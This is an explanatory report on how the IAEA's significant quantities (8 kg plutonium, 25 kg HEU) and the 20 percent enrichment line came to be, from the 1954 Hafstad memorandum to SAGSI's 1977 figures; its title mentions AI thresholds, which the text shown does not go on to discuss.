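# The IAEA's Significant Quantities and the 20 Percent Enrichment Line: How Fixed Numbers Came to Stand for Nuclear Weapon Risk, and What They Show About AI Thresholds

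## What the numbers are and what they stand for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks whether civil nuclear material stays in civil use. These checks are called safeguards. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the material they find there, take samples, and install seals and cameras. Most countries accept safeguards because they have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and agree to let the IAEA verify that they keep the promise.

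No inspector can account for every gram in a factory that handles uranium by the tonne, so the IAEA has had to decide how much missing material is too much. It works from a short list of fixed amounts called significant quantities (SQs). The IAEA (2022) gives the current values in its *Safeguards Glossary*, a handbook of terms first published in 1980:

| Material | IAEA class | One significant quantity |
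|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80 percent plutonium-238) | Direct-use | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | Direct-use | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | Direct-use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20 percent, including low-enriched, natural and depleted | Indirect-use | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
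| Thorium | Indirect-use | 20 tonnes of thorium |

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) has the same table, down to the footnotes.

### The materials in the table

Reactors and nuclear weapons both release energy by fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus. Each split releases one or more new neutrons, and if enough of them split other nuclei, the chain reaction sustains itself. A material is fissile if even slow neutrons can split its nuclei. The fissile materials relevant to this report are uranium-235, uranium-233 and plutonium-239. The number in each name identifies the isotope. Isotopes of an element share the same chemistry but have different numbers of neutrons.

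In a small piece of fissile material, too many neutrons escape for a chain reaction to continue. The critical mass is the smallest amount that can sustain one. Physics determines this amount, which varies with the material's composition, shape and surroundings, so an element has no single critical mass.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is not fissile. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and the word also refers to the resulting percentage. Uranium enriched above the natural level but below 20 percent is called low-enriched (LEU), and uranium at 20 percent or more is called highly enriched (HEU). A typical power reactor uses uranium enriched to 3.5 to 5 percent, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a primer from a US advocacy group, while weapons-grade uranium is usually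 enriched to 90 percent or more. Depleted uranium, most of it left over from enrichment, contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium.

Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Reactors make it when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the spent fuel until reprocessing separates it out. Thorium is not fissile, but it has an SQ because it turns into uranium-233 in a similar way.

The table's middle column records a judgement about how far each material is from a weapon. The IAEA classes material as direct-use if it regards it as usable in a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or transmutation (the conversion of one isotope into another, as in a reactor). All other nuclear material is indirect-use. The direct-use class includes plutonium still inside spent fuel, but the IAEA separates irradiated from unirradiated direct-use material because irradiated material would take more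 time and effort to convert. Plutonium of any isotopic mix is direct-use, except the rare kind that contains 80 percent or more plutonium-238. Uranium moves from indirect-use to direct-use at 20 percent enrichment.

### Why the rules follow the material

The NPT's inspection system focuses mostly on uranium, plutonium and thorium because the alternatives, knowledge, machinery and weapons laboratories, looked hard to control. In an early 1980s booklet explaining safeguards to outsiders, the IAEA recounted that governments had declassified all nuclear technology except enrichment, and that ten or more countries had acquired enrichment anyway. It estimated that some twenty to twenty-five countries had the technical ability to take another route, separating plutonium from spent fuel. Embargoes had slowed the spread, but the agency expected them to become less and less effective and thought they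 might even push some states to build their own plants outside safeguards.

Material was harder to get than knowledge. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), called the difficulty of obtaining plutonium or HEU "the greatest single obstacle" for most countries that might want a weapon. It estimated that even the simplest domestic route would require a modest technological base and hundreds of millions of dollars, and that discovery could bring pressure from rivals and the wider world. The Union of Concerned Scientists still describes the lack of weapon-usable material as the main constraint. Enrichment is difficult because the isotopes it separates are almost identical chemically and physically. Plutonium is easier to separate from uranium because it is a different element, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the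 work requires heavily shielded plants.

So every way of making a weapon requires material that a country has to mine, import or make, and that an inspector can weigh. Safeguards were therefore designed around material. According to the IAEA booklet, nuclear material is their principal object under the NPT, rather than nuclear facilities as such, to the point that the agency's right to inspect a plant said to contain no material was "somewhat unclear". This also limits what inspectors can conclude. A weapon requires much more than material, so the amount a country holds measures only its opportunity to build one. When IAEA analysts map the technical routes by which a state could acquire weapon-usable material, they do not judge whether the state intends to follow one.

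SQs are used in inspections to check whether a government is cheating. Protecting material from thieves and terrorists, called physical protection, is a separate problem with its own categories of material. Each state is responsible for its own physical protection, and the IAEA has no legal authority over it.

### Reading the definition

The IAEA defines a significant quantity (SQ) as the approximate amount of a nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The agency adds that the values allow for unavoidable losses in conversion and manufacture, and that they are not the same as critical masses.

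The values are approximate, round numbers without error bars. For example, the LEU row lists 10 tonnes of natural uranium as the alternative to 75 kg of uranium-235, but natural uranium is 0.7 percent uranium-235, so 10 tonnes contain about 70 kg. Each value also applies to a material in every chemical form, whether metal, powder or spent fuel.

The phrase that readers most often overlook is *cannot be excluded*, which describes the limit of an inspector's confidence. The IAEA's planning treats a loss of less than one SQ as tolerable, but if an SQ or more is missing, the agency can no longer rule out that the material could be used to make a weapon. How cautious this standard is depends on an unstated assumption about the skill of whoever has the material, because a more capable state could make a weapon with less. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the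 US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium for its equivalent of the SQ, half the IAEA's figure. Moore attributes the gap to different assumptions about the adversary, so it does not mean that either agency made a measurement error.

An SQ differs from a critical mass for two reasons. First, it includes an allowance for losses. A state that diverted material would spoil some of it or leave some behind while making a finished component, and the IAEA counts all the material taken from the plant, including these losses. Second, a critical mass changes with the arrangement of the material, while an SQ stays the same unless the IAEA revises it.

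Moore wrote his note to correct two popular readings of the SQ. One is that an SQ is roughly the material for a single bomb. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, had described it as commonly understood to mean about enough for one weapon like the Nagasaki bomb, though Moore supposes that he was only simplifying. The other is that an SQ is the *minimum* for a bomb. The "one bomb" reading seems a forgivable shorthand, but the "minimum" reading is harmful because it implies that the loss of 7 kg of plutonium could not matter, and nothing in the definition supports that. An SQ is a threshold for planning inspections, so it sets the amount that inspectors undertake to notice and gives no assurance about smaller amounts.

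According to its foreword, the glossary has no legal status and is not a basis for settling disputes over what a safeguards agreement means. The 20 percent line has stronger legal standing because the definition of HEU also appears in the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, the template for the agreements that give inspectors wider access.

### Amount and concentration

The SQs and the 20 percent line are hazard proxies, which are measurable quantities that a rule uses in place of a danger it cannot measure directly. The danger here is that some government will turn civil material into a weapon, which depends on engineering skill, hidden workshops and decisions that nobody outside the government may know about. No instrument can measure these factors, but a scale and a laboratory can establish how much uranium is in a drum and how enriched it is.

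The SQ is a proxy based on amount. It sets how large a loss inspectors must be able to detect, and so how often and how closely they have to look. The 20 percent line is a proxy based on concentration, and it sorts material into classes that are treated differently. The table combines the two, which produces an odd jump at the boundary. A batch of 125 kg of uranium at exactly 20 percent contains 25 kg of uranium-235 and counts as one SQ. At 19.9 percent, the batch is almost the same, with about 24.9 kg of uranium-235, but it counts as only a third of an SQ because below 20 percent an SQ is 75 kg of uranium-235 instead of 25 kg.

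Nothing in physics requires a step at 20 percent. The IAEA's agreements with states also use a smooth measure called the effective kilogram, which for uranium enriched to 1 percent or more is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, written as a fraction. By this measure, 100 kg of uranium comes to 4 effective kilograms at 20 percent enrichment, 3.96 at 19.9 percent and 1 at 10 percent. The smooth measure follows the material more closely near the line, but the step gives everyone a class they can name and a line a government can promise to stay under.

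That convenience is much of what any regulator gains from a proxy. The UK's emergency-planning rules for premises that hold radioactive substances use listed quantities. The UK government's *Schedule 1 methodology Report* describes the values in the 2001 version, which covered more than 700 radioactive isotopes, as "a simple means" of deciding whether the rules apply. An operator only has to compare the stock on the premises with the figure listed for that isotope, without modelling an accident.

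Fixed numbers also help an international inspectorate treat states equally. Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA drew up its Safeguards Criteria, a set of standard inspection activities for each type of facility. They rest on the premise that no one can rule out a state's ability to turn diverted material into weapon components, "regardless of State-specific factors". Inspectors therefore didn't have to judge whether a country was trustworthy or its engineers competent before deciding how much plutonium to look for. States that distrust each other can accept a figure of 8 kg far more easily than a ranking of suspects. Since the early 2000s the agency has tailored its approach to individual states, and it now weighs six listed factors, such as a country's fuel cycle and its record of cooperation. It still uses the SQ, defining an acquisition path as the series of steps by which a state could obtain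 one SQ.

A proxy leaves out some of what affects risk. In January 2025, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that handles weapons and non-proliferation, named four factors that affect the proliferation risk of reactor fuel: the type of reactor and the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel. The SQ and the 20 percent line capture only quantity and enrichment.

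A proxy is also only as good as the reasoning that ties it to the danger, and the IAEA explains that reasoning more fully for some thresholds than for others. For radioactive sources that could injure people, its *Dangerous Quantities of Radioactive Material (D-Values)* (2006) gives thresholds for over 400 isotopes and explains their basis in detail. Each threshold is tied to a stated harm, either death or a permanent injury that lowers a person's quality of life. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines the SQs and lists their values but does not explain how they were derived. Outsiders have had to piece the reasoning together from documents such as a 1954 memorandum on the enrichment line and a 1977 US cable that became public only after declassification.

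### Who uses the numbers

Inspectors at a plant aim to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one SQ or more, and the agency bases its detection goals on that amount. The SQ also lets the IAEA add up different kinds of nuclear material. In its report on safeguards in 2019, the IAEA (2020) stated that the 131 countries for which it had drawn up tailored approaches held 97 percent of the nuclear material under safeguards in states with comprehensive agreements, "by significant quantity". In a percentage by weight, tonnes of natural uranium would have counted far more than kilograms of plutonium.

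The NPT forbids its members to supply nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards, so fuel exported to such a state is subject to the IAEA's counting rules. Designers of many proposed small modular reactors favor high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 10 and just under 20 percent, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025). Today's light-water reactors use less than 5 percent. HALEU is still classed as "low-enriched" and keeps the 75 kg SQ.

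The SQ was chosen to set how large a loss of material inspectors must be able to notice, but governments and newspapers use it to convert kilograms of nuclear material into a number of bombs. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran has several tons of nuclear material outside IAEA's scope* leads with a remark by Moshe Edri, the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, that Iran's 440 kg of enriched uranium is "equivalent to more than 10 nuclear devices". Reuters's *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) puts the stock at 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for 10 weapons "according to an IAEA yardstick". Sixty percent of 440.9 kg is about 265 kg of uranium-235, and dividing that by the 25 kg SQ gives 10.6. Murphy adds the condition "if enriched further", which the IAEA's table does not include because uranium at 60 percent is already direct-use material.

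## 1954 to 1980: how 20 percent became the line

The 20 percent line began as a condition on American exports. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers hand over some of their uranium and other fissionable material to a new international agency for peaceful use. The program that followed, Atoms for Peace, reversed the policy of the Truman administration, which had tried to preserve the American monopoly on atomic weapons for as long as possible.

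Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (2016), describe several motives for the change. One was propaganda, meant to calm public dread of the bomb at home and to show a peaceful side of US policy abroad. Eisenhower also believed that the United States could spare the uranium more easily than the Soviet Union could. Another motive was commercial. A country that wanted nuclear power would first buy a research reactor, a small machine that makes neutrons for experiments, medical isotopes and training, and the company that sold it might later sell the country a power station. Soviet officials objected, and in May 1954 their foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the spread of power reactors would increase the amount of material available for weapons.

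In August 1954 the National Security Council, which coordinates US foreign and military policy for the president, recommended that the United States help other countries build research reactors and supply the fuel, on the condition that the uranium be of less than weapon quality. No one in the government had defined weapon quality.

### The Hafstad memorandum

Lawrence Hafstad had to define it. He was director of reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran both the weapons program and civil nuclear work. His answer is in the AEC's *Research Reactors for Foreign Application* (1954), a paper marked "secret" and "draft" that the government later declassified. He could not use American practice as a guide, because American research reactors commonly ran on uranium enriched to 93 percent, and nobody proposed to export that.

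Hafstad first considered the strictest possible definition, which would exclude any uranium that could explode under any circumstances. One estimate put the lowest enrichment that could explode at about 5 percent, but it assumed an unlimited mass of material. He also pointed out that every working reactor contains a critical mass and can run out of control, so any reactor was "a low grade weapon" on a strict enough reading. A ban on that basis would have kept the program from starting, so he needed a standard tied to weapons that somebody might actually build.

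Hafstad consulted Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. It told him that uranium enriched to 10 percent was not suitable for any practical weapon, although "no definite upper limit can be set". He therefore recommended treating uranium enriched to 10 percent or less as not of weapons quality in any amount.

Above 10 percent enrichment, he also proposed to limit how much uranium each country could hold, because a government that never has enough material cannot build a weapon with it. For uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, he set the cap on a country's total holding at the smallest amount he estimated could produce a one-kiloton explosion (equal to a thousand tons of TNT). At 20 percent, the cap was 31 kg of uranium. He wrote that material below the cap was "not of weapons significance".

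The one-kiloton criterion was cautious for its time. Brown and Glaser note that the first nuclear weapons had yields of 15 to 20 kilotons, while the largest conventional bombs reach about 10 tons. But the cap had no built-in margin. Hafstad acknowledged that a country holding the full amount of 20 percent uranium could in theory make a single one-kiloton weapon, and he accepted the risk because doing so would take "the utmost ingenuity".

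The IAEA later classed all uranium below 20 percent as indirect-use, meaning that it can't be used in an explosive as it stands. Hafstad, however, considered uranium between 10 and 20 percent significant for weapons once a country had enough of it. Brown and Glaser call the memorandum "not entirely consistent" with the IAEA's definition, which seems an understatement. The amounts also differ, since 31 kg of uranium at 20 percent contains about 6.2 kg of uranium-235, roughly a quarter of the 25 kg in one SQ of HEU.

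### Why the line was not 10 percent

Hafstad chose 20 percent because of how lower enrichment would affect the reactors. The simplest rule would have been to export nothing above 10 percent, if uranium at that level was safe in any amount.

Scientists value a research reactor for the intensity of its neutron beam. Fuel of lower enrichment contains more uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons, so the reactor needs extra uranium-235 to compensate. Going from 93 to 20 percent fuel raised the uranium-235 requirement by only 20 to 25 percent. With 10 percent fuel, a reactor might need two or three times as much uranium-235 as with 93 percent fuel, and its power would have to rise by a similar factor to maintain the neutron intensity. Hafstad expected that to add significantly to the cost, especially for the more powerful designs.

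According to the memorandum, the Materials Testing Reactor in Idaho, the most powerful reactor it lists at 30 megawatts, held 4.6 kg of uranium-235 at 93 percent enrichment and would need 5.75 kg at 20 percent. A small "swimming pool" reactor would need 3 kg instead of 2.4 kg. No American reactor yet ran on fuel enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, but Hafstad thought that designers could adapt the existing types by changing only the fuel elements. The main difficulty was that, with the usual alloy, the lower-enriched fuel would take up five to ten times the volume, so manufacturers would have to pack uranium into it more densely. In August 1955 the physicist Alvin Weinberg told an international conference that two American reactors had already tested sample 20 percent fuel elements of the type intended for foreign countries.

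Hafstad justified going above 10 percent by citing reactor fuel requirements. He wrote that these rose sharply below 20 percent in most designs, and that "for this reason" it would be advantageous to supply limited quantities at up to 20 percent. So the number marks the enrichment level below which reactors started to become expensive. Nothing in the memorandum suggests that uranium's usefulness for weapons changes at 20 percent. The cap was there to control the risk that came with the cheaper reactors.

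A quick reader of the paper could easily miss the cap on each country's total, which appears only in the recommendations and the appendix. The opening summary describes the four suitable reactor types as based on a determination that uranium at 20 percent or less "is considered not of weapons quality". An official who read only the first page would have seen the 20 percent line without the cap, which is the rule that eventually prevailed.

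### How the cap failed

For a short time the United States did apply a cap. In July 1955 it signed an agreement with Israel, one of a series on research reactors. The text in the United Nations' treaty series, *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (1955), limited Israel to 6 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at most 20 percent. At 20 percent, that is 30 kg of uranium, so close to Hafstad's 31 kg that the limit probably came from his calculation. The AEC leased the fuel instead of selling it, required Israel to return it after use, and could ask for its representatives to observe the reactor and the material.

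But the agreement already let the AEC supply as much fuel beyond the 6 kg as it thought necessary to keep the reactor running while used fuel cooled in Israel or while fuel was in transit. The stated aim of this exception was to give Israel the maximum use of the 6 kg. Hafstad had wanted to limit a country's total holding, which includes used fuel at a reactor site, but in practice the figure limited the fuel in service.

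Hafstad had also misjudged what customers would want. He expected many of them to choose very small reactors, or experimental assemblies that produce almost no power, and thought that most of the material could be supplied at 10 percent or less if necessary. He recommended initially setting aside 100 kg of uranium-235, enough for three to fifty facilities. But American companies sold several countries reactors based on the Materials Testing Reactor, and many buyers soon preferred 20 percent enrichment. Brown and Glaser give examples in Brazil, Denmark and Germany that started up in 1957 and 1958, most of them at 5 megawatts. A typical reactor of this kind held 20 to 30 kg of 20 percent uranium in its core, so one reactor could use nearly all of a country's allowance before its first refuelling. Germany and Japan, which were each building more than one facility, would soon have exceeded theirs.

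Hafstad's own figures pointed to this problem. For the Materials Testing Reactor on 20 percent fuel, he listed 5.75 kg of uranium-235, or just under 29 kg of total uranium, and a nominal fuel cycle of 32 days. A country that bought a full-power copy would have exceeded the cap within weeks unless it sent its used fuel abroad almost at once, which was impossible because the fuel had to cool first.

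The United States also began to relax the enrichment limit. By 1957 it had agreed to let Australia, Switzerland and the Netherlands each have up to 6 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 90 percent for a materials testing reactor. It allowed Belgium 8 kg, apparently to show that Belgium was a favored partner. In April 1958 the AEC announced that friendly countries could obtain HEU for materials testing reactors, and for research reactors with up to 8 kg of uranium-235 in the core, if they had signed an agreement with full safeguards against military use. The AEC expected the first case to be a Danish request for 90 percent enriched reactor fuel.

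The 8 kg limit applied to each reactor's core, so a country with three reactors could have up to 8 kg in each. Hafstad's cap could not be kept after the change, because applying it to weapon-grade uranium would have limited each country to about 2 kg, which Brown and Glaser point out is too little for any research reactor in the megawatt range.

HEU soon became the standard fuel for research reactors supplied by the United States, and most of the existing ones switched to it from LEU. Exports reached almost 2.7 tonnes in 1967 alone. By 1978 the United States had exported almost 18 tonnes of HEU as research reactor fuel. That is several hundred SQs, the unit the IAEA later adopted, without subtracting what the reactors burned.

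Brown and Glaser write that the United States abandoned the 20 percent principle altogether in 1958. That is fair for research reactors, but the supply agreements it made soon afterwards with the IAEA and with Euratom, the European nuclear community, still used the number. The IAEA agreement set 20 percent as the normal ceiling and allowed higher enrichments for research and testing by mutual consent, while the Euratom agreement kept 20 percent as the limit for power reactor fuel. Officials who later wanted a boundary between ordinary and sensitive uranium could take one from these agreements.

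### The limit returns without the cap

India's nuclear test in 1974 led American officials to reconsider their nuclear exports. Under President Jimmy Carter, any shipment of more than 15 kg of HEU needed the president's direct approval. In 1978 the government set up the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors program, based at Argonne National Laboratory, to develop LEU fuels that could replace HEU in civilian reactors. Program officials told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over civil nuclear regulation from the AEC, that they worried mainly that someone could divert the fuel during fabrication, transport or storage, before a reactor had burned much of it.

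The new program returned to an idea from 1954, when Hafstad identified denser fuel as the way to run a reactor on 20 percent uranium, because packing in more uranium makes up for the smaller share of uranium-235. After 1958 there was little reason to pursue this, since reactor operators could order more highly enriched fuel of the existing kind. Reactor performance had helped to set the 20 percent line, and it was again a constraint on the new program, which aimed to convert reactors without a significant loss of performance or rise in operating costs.

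Nobody revived Hafstad's proposal to limit how much uranium of up to 20 percent enrichment a country could receive, and Brown and Glaser found no sign that anyone considered it. This is understandable, because replacing 93 percent fuel with 20 percent fuel was a large improvement even by Hafstad's standard, and a cap of 31 kg would have made many of the conversions impossible. It would have been odd to refuse a country safer fuel because it needed more than 31 kg. Still, the 1978 policy included only the limit on enrichment, although the 1954 reasoning had also relied on a limit on amount.

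### The line in American security rules

Twenty percent also entered the rules for guarding uranium inside the United States, but the public record on this is much thinner. In the mid-1960s, private companies were beginning to own nuclear material, which previously only the government had owned. The AEC produced a classified report, *Study of Strategic Importance of Nuclear Materials*, dated December 5, 1966, to work out how much protection each material needed.

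Outsiders know the study largely through the Atomic Energy Commission's *Report of the Advisory Panel on Safeguarding Special Nuclear Material* (1967), written by a seven-member panel that had access to it. ("Special nuclear material" is the American legal term for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium.) The panel called the study "invaluable" and recommended it as a basis for deciding how often to inspect a plant and how precisely to measure its stocks, but did not reproduce the study's reasoning. The members included executives from Westinghouse, the engineering company Bechtel and a Pennsylvania electric utility, as well as a lawyer, a retired accountant and the director of a research center in Buffalo.

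The panel found that domestic protection was loose. Until shortly before, the AEC had relied mainly on the material's high price and on criminal law to deter licensees from misusing it, and licensees had to meet no specific standard of physical protection. The members worried most about plutonium. They cited a forecast that the world's reactors would make more than 100 kg of it a day by 1980, enough for many weapons a day.

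The panel's own thresholds did not depend on a 20 percent line. It treated more than 5 kg of contained uranium-235, uranium-233 or plutonium as a significant quantity (an American usage, unrelated to the IAEA's later SQ), and it counted uranium-235 at any enrichment. An AEC accounting rule of February 1967 had used the same figure. The panel also proposed to exempt any facility with less than 350 grams from special safeguards. A thief could in principle collect enough for a weapon from many such facilities, but the panel thought that this would take an unreasonable amount of collusion, and that a loss hidden in the measurement errors of a large plant was the greater danger. Its second reason was that 350 grams was already the most that some US states could license under their own authority, so the figure, like the 20 percent line, was partly a matter of administrative convenience.

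*The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Kemp, Lyman and colleagues, 2024) traces the later security rules back to the 1966 study. According to the paper, the study ultimately led the AEC to exempt any quantity of uranium below 20 percent, and in 1979 the NRC adopted 20 percent as the lowest enrichment it considered weapons-usable. However, *Physical Protection of Category II and III Material* (Minogue and Dircks, 1979), the staff paper that put the 1979 rule before the NRC's commissioners, described the 20 percent line as part of regulations already in force. Those regulations applied mainly to plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, in amounts of at least five "formula kilograms", a weighted total in which plutonium counts for more than uranium-235. The staff proposed a lighter layer of protection for smaller amounts and for LEU.

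The definitions are in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Value/Impact Assessment* of the rule. For uranium alone, the old and new categories together looked like this:

| Enrichment of the uranium | Full protection | "Moderate strategic significance" | "Low strategic significance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent or more | 5 kg of uranium-235 or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | More than 15 grams, up to 1 kg |
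| 10 to just under 20 percent | Never | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 10 kg |
| Above natural to just under 10 percent | Never | Never | 10 kg or more |

Hafstad's 10 percent boundary remains as the division between the last two rows. Amount also still matters, since a larger stock of 10 to 20 percent uranium moves from low to moderate significance, but no higher. A hundred tonnes at 19.9 percent would have had the same classification as 51 kg. Moderate significance begins at 10 kg of uranium-235, which at these enrichments means at least 50 kg of uranium, well above the 31 kg that Hafstad would have let a country hold at 20 percent.

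For material in the two lower categories, the NRC wanted licensees to detect a theft but did not require them to be able to prevent one. This kept the rule cheap. The staff estimated that it would cost an average of about $5,000 a year for each of the 37 facilities with material of moderate significance and about $300 a year for each of the 61 in the low category.

Some licensees asked why they should guard LEU. Minogue and Dircks answered that terrorists probably couldn't enrich stolen uranium, but a foreign government could. They added that enriching natural uranium to 3 percent takes about half the work needed to reach 93 percent. They treated LEU only as raw material for HEU and did not address Hafstad's concern that uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent might be usable in a weapon without further enrichment.

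The staff also wrote that a stock of 4.9 formula kilograms is almost as important as one of 5.0, but that the existing rules contained no specific protection for the smaller stock. Their remedy was to add lower steps beneath the top one, which made the cutoff by quantity less abrupt for HEU. The cutoff at 20 percent enrichment stayed as sharp as before, even for a large stock enriched to just below that level.

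### What remains classified

Kemp and colleagues say that because the details remain classified, it is unclear why the AEC and then the NRC set aside the 1954 finding about uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent. They offer some plausible reasons. Fuel in this range was rare and went mostly to research reactors, each of which held too little for a practical weapon, and regulators did not expect thieves to rob several reactors at once. The AEC's advisers also expected the industry to run on plutonium, a far more attractive bomb material, so the extra risk from 10 to 20 percent uranium would have looked small by comparison.

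The surviving documents give this some support. The 1967 panel based its 350-gram exemption on the same doubt that anyone would gather material from many small sites. The 1979 rule exempted small sealed neutron sources containing plutonium, most of them at universities, because Minogue and Dircks reasoned that a thief would have to steal from many widely separated places without being detected. But both exemptions concern small stocks, and neither explains a rule that left out large ones. The reasoning may have been sound for the reactors of the 1960s. Without the 1966 study, outsiders can't check whether it covered tonnes of uranium at 19 percent, or even whether the 20 percent exemption came from it.

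The technical basis of the 1954 memorandum is similarly hidden. Hafstad reported what Los Alamos had concluded about 10 percent uranium but not how. Thirty years later J. Carson Mark, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division, told Congress that uranium was usable in weapons down to 10 percent, which broadly agrees with Hafstad's boundary. Kemp and colleagues cite both the memorandum and the testimony in challenging the treatment of fuel just under 20 percent, though they rely mainly on their own estimates.

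### The international endorsement of 1980

By the end of the 1970s, the 20 percent line had wide support outside the United States. In 1977 the Carter administration helped launch the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study in which 66 countries looked for ways to keep civil nuclear power from spreading weapons. In 1980 its working group on advanced reactors issued a report that treated trade in HEU as a proliferation risk and recommended lowering the enrichment of research reactor fuel, preferably to 20 percent or less. In a passage that Brown and Glaser quote, the report described that level as "internationally recognized to be a fully adequate isotopic barrier" to using the uranium in weapons.

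The working group's phrase went much further than Hafstad had. He had accepted up to 31 kg of 20 percent uranium per country, and had relied on the difficulty of making a weapon from it. The phrase has no limit on amount. It also relies on recognition of the 20 percent line, which was less settled than it sounds, since a US cable of 1977 still put the line at 10 percent. The American decision had itself influenced that recognition, because the United States wrote the supply agreements with a 20 percent ceiling that countries had been signing since 1955.

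## 1967 to 1980: how 8 kg and 25 kg were chosen

The 20 percent line began with American export policy, but the IAEA traces its 8 kg and 25 kg to a United Nations study that had nothing to do with inspections. In December 1966 the General Assembly asked the secretary-general, U Thant, for a report on the effects of using nuclear weapons and on what acquiring them would mean for a country's security and economy. He appointed twelve experts from twelve countries, including the British government's chief scientific adviser, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission and the head of Sweden's defense research institute. They signed a unanimous report on October 6, 1967, and the United Nations published it in 1968 as *Effects of the Possible Use of Nuclear Weapons*.

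The two figures appear in an annex on the cost of warheads. The experts needed an amount of material per warhead that they could multiply by a price per kilogram. They assumed a warhead of about 20 kilotons, roughly the size of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, and estimated that it would need "some eight kilogrammes" of plutonium or about 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium. A small program that made one such warhead a year for ten years would use 80 kg of plutonium, at an overall cost of $11 million per warhead. At ten warheads a year, the cost would fall to $2 million each.

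Round numbers were good enough for this purpose. The experts' estimates of the cost of plutonium ran from $120,000 to $900,000 per kilogram, depending mainly on the scale of production, so an error of a kilogram or two per warhead would have made little difference to their conclusion. This was that only about six countries, besides the five that already had nuclear weapons, could build even a modest nuclear force without diverting a major part of their technical resources from other work.

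The experts took both amounts from a Swedish study made for the report. They cited the study without a title or author. The Swedish defense research institute may well have produced it, since the institute's director general, Martin Fehrm, was one of the twelve experts, but the report does not confirm this. The annex omits the study's reasoning about the amounts. The experts had few other sources, because military secrecy severely limited what had been published about making warheads.

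The experts based their cost estimates on "a modern industrial nation" with experience in nuclear power, aircraft and space technology. They added that the Swedish study probably covered only fairly crude testing of a single type of warhead. They therefore seem to have had in mind a technically strong country at the start of a weapons program, with little experience refining its designs. They did not present 8 kg or 25 kg as the least that any country could use.

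By the end of 1967 there were two sets of expert figures, including the 5 kg threshold from the American panel on theft. Neither group of experts had been thinking about international inspectors.

### A phrase without a number

After the NPT came into force, the IAEA drew up a model agreement in the early 1970s (INFCIRC/153) for inspecting all the nuclear material in a country that had joined the treaty. Paragraph 28 defines the technical objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". It does not define "timely" or give a figure for "significant quantities", which inspectors needed.

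The vagueness was deliberate, according to Carl Bennett, the American member of the advisory group that later had to interpret the phrase. *Briefing by Carl Bennett on Forthcoming Meeting of Standing Advisory Group* (1977) is a partly declassified transcript of his meeting that December with the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He told them that so many nations had helped write the agreement that they had left its technical portions open, and that phrases such as "early detection" had no quantitative meaning.

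The group was the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI). Bennett credited its creation mainly to Japan, which had made it one of the conditions for ratifying the NPT. A Japanese expert, Ryukichi Imai, had argued in a paper from about 1973 that the agreement left room for a committee of specialists to interpret it. Bennett thought the Japanese were concerned about equal treatment and wanted to assure their public that the inspections they had accepted were the same as everyone else's. They also wanted the group to answer to the IAEA's Board of Governors, on which member states sit, but the director general persuaded them that it should answer to him.

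SAGSI first met in the first week of December 1975, shortly before Japan ratified the treaty. It originally had ten members, according to *SAGSI*, an account by Carlson, an Australian official who chaired the group from 2001 to 2006. The first chairman was Jennekens, a Canadian. Imai was a member, and others came from Britain, France and India. They met for a week at a time, usually twice a year, and did not let national diplomats attend.

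SAGSI's members served as individuals but had ties to their governments. According to Carlson, governments had to consent to each appointment, and nominees usually belonged to the safeguards establishment at home. The US Department of Energy, for example, paid Bennett's salary, and he spent about half his time on SAGSI's business. Early on, he had asked to meet regularly with officials from the interested US agencies because he wanted to know the American position, though he did not consider himself bound by it.

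The IAEA's staff wanted SAGSI to start with the numbers, because they were having considerable trouble deciding how large a loss to look for. The members put that question off and in mid-1976 worked first on designing a regular report on how well inspections were working, because several of them, including Bennett, felt that nothing would improve until the agency had to account for its performance.

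SAGSI delivered its numbers in 1977, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), written by a physicist who considers the values far too high. The group had identified four parameters that needed values: the significant quantity, the time within which inspectors should detect a loss, the probability of detection, and the probability of a false alarm. It offered the values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections and was careful not to call them requirements. Cochran writes that SAGSI had considered the problem for several years, but by the end of 1977 the group was only two years old and had spent part of that time on the performance report.

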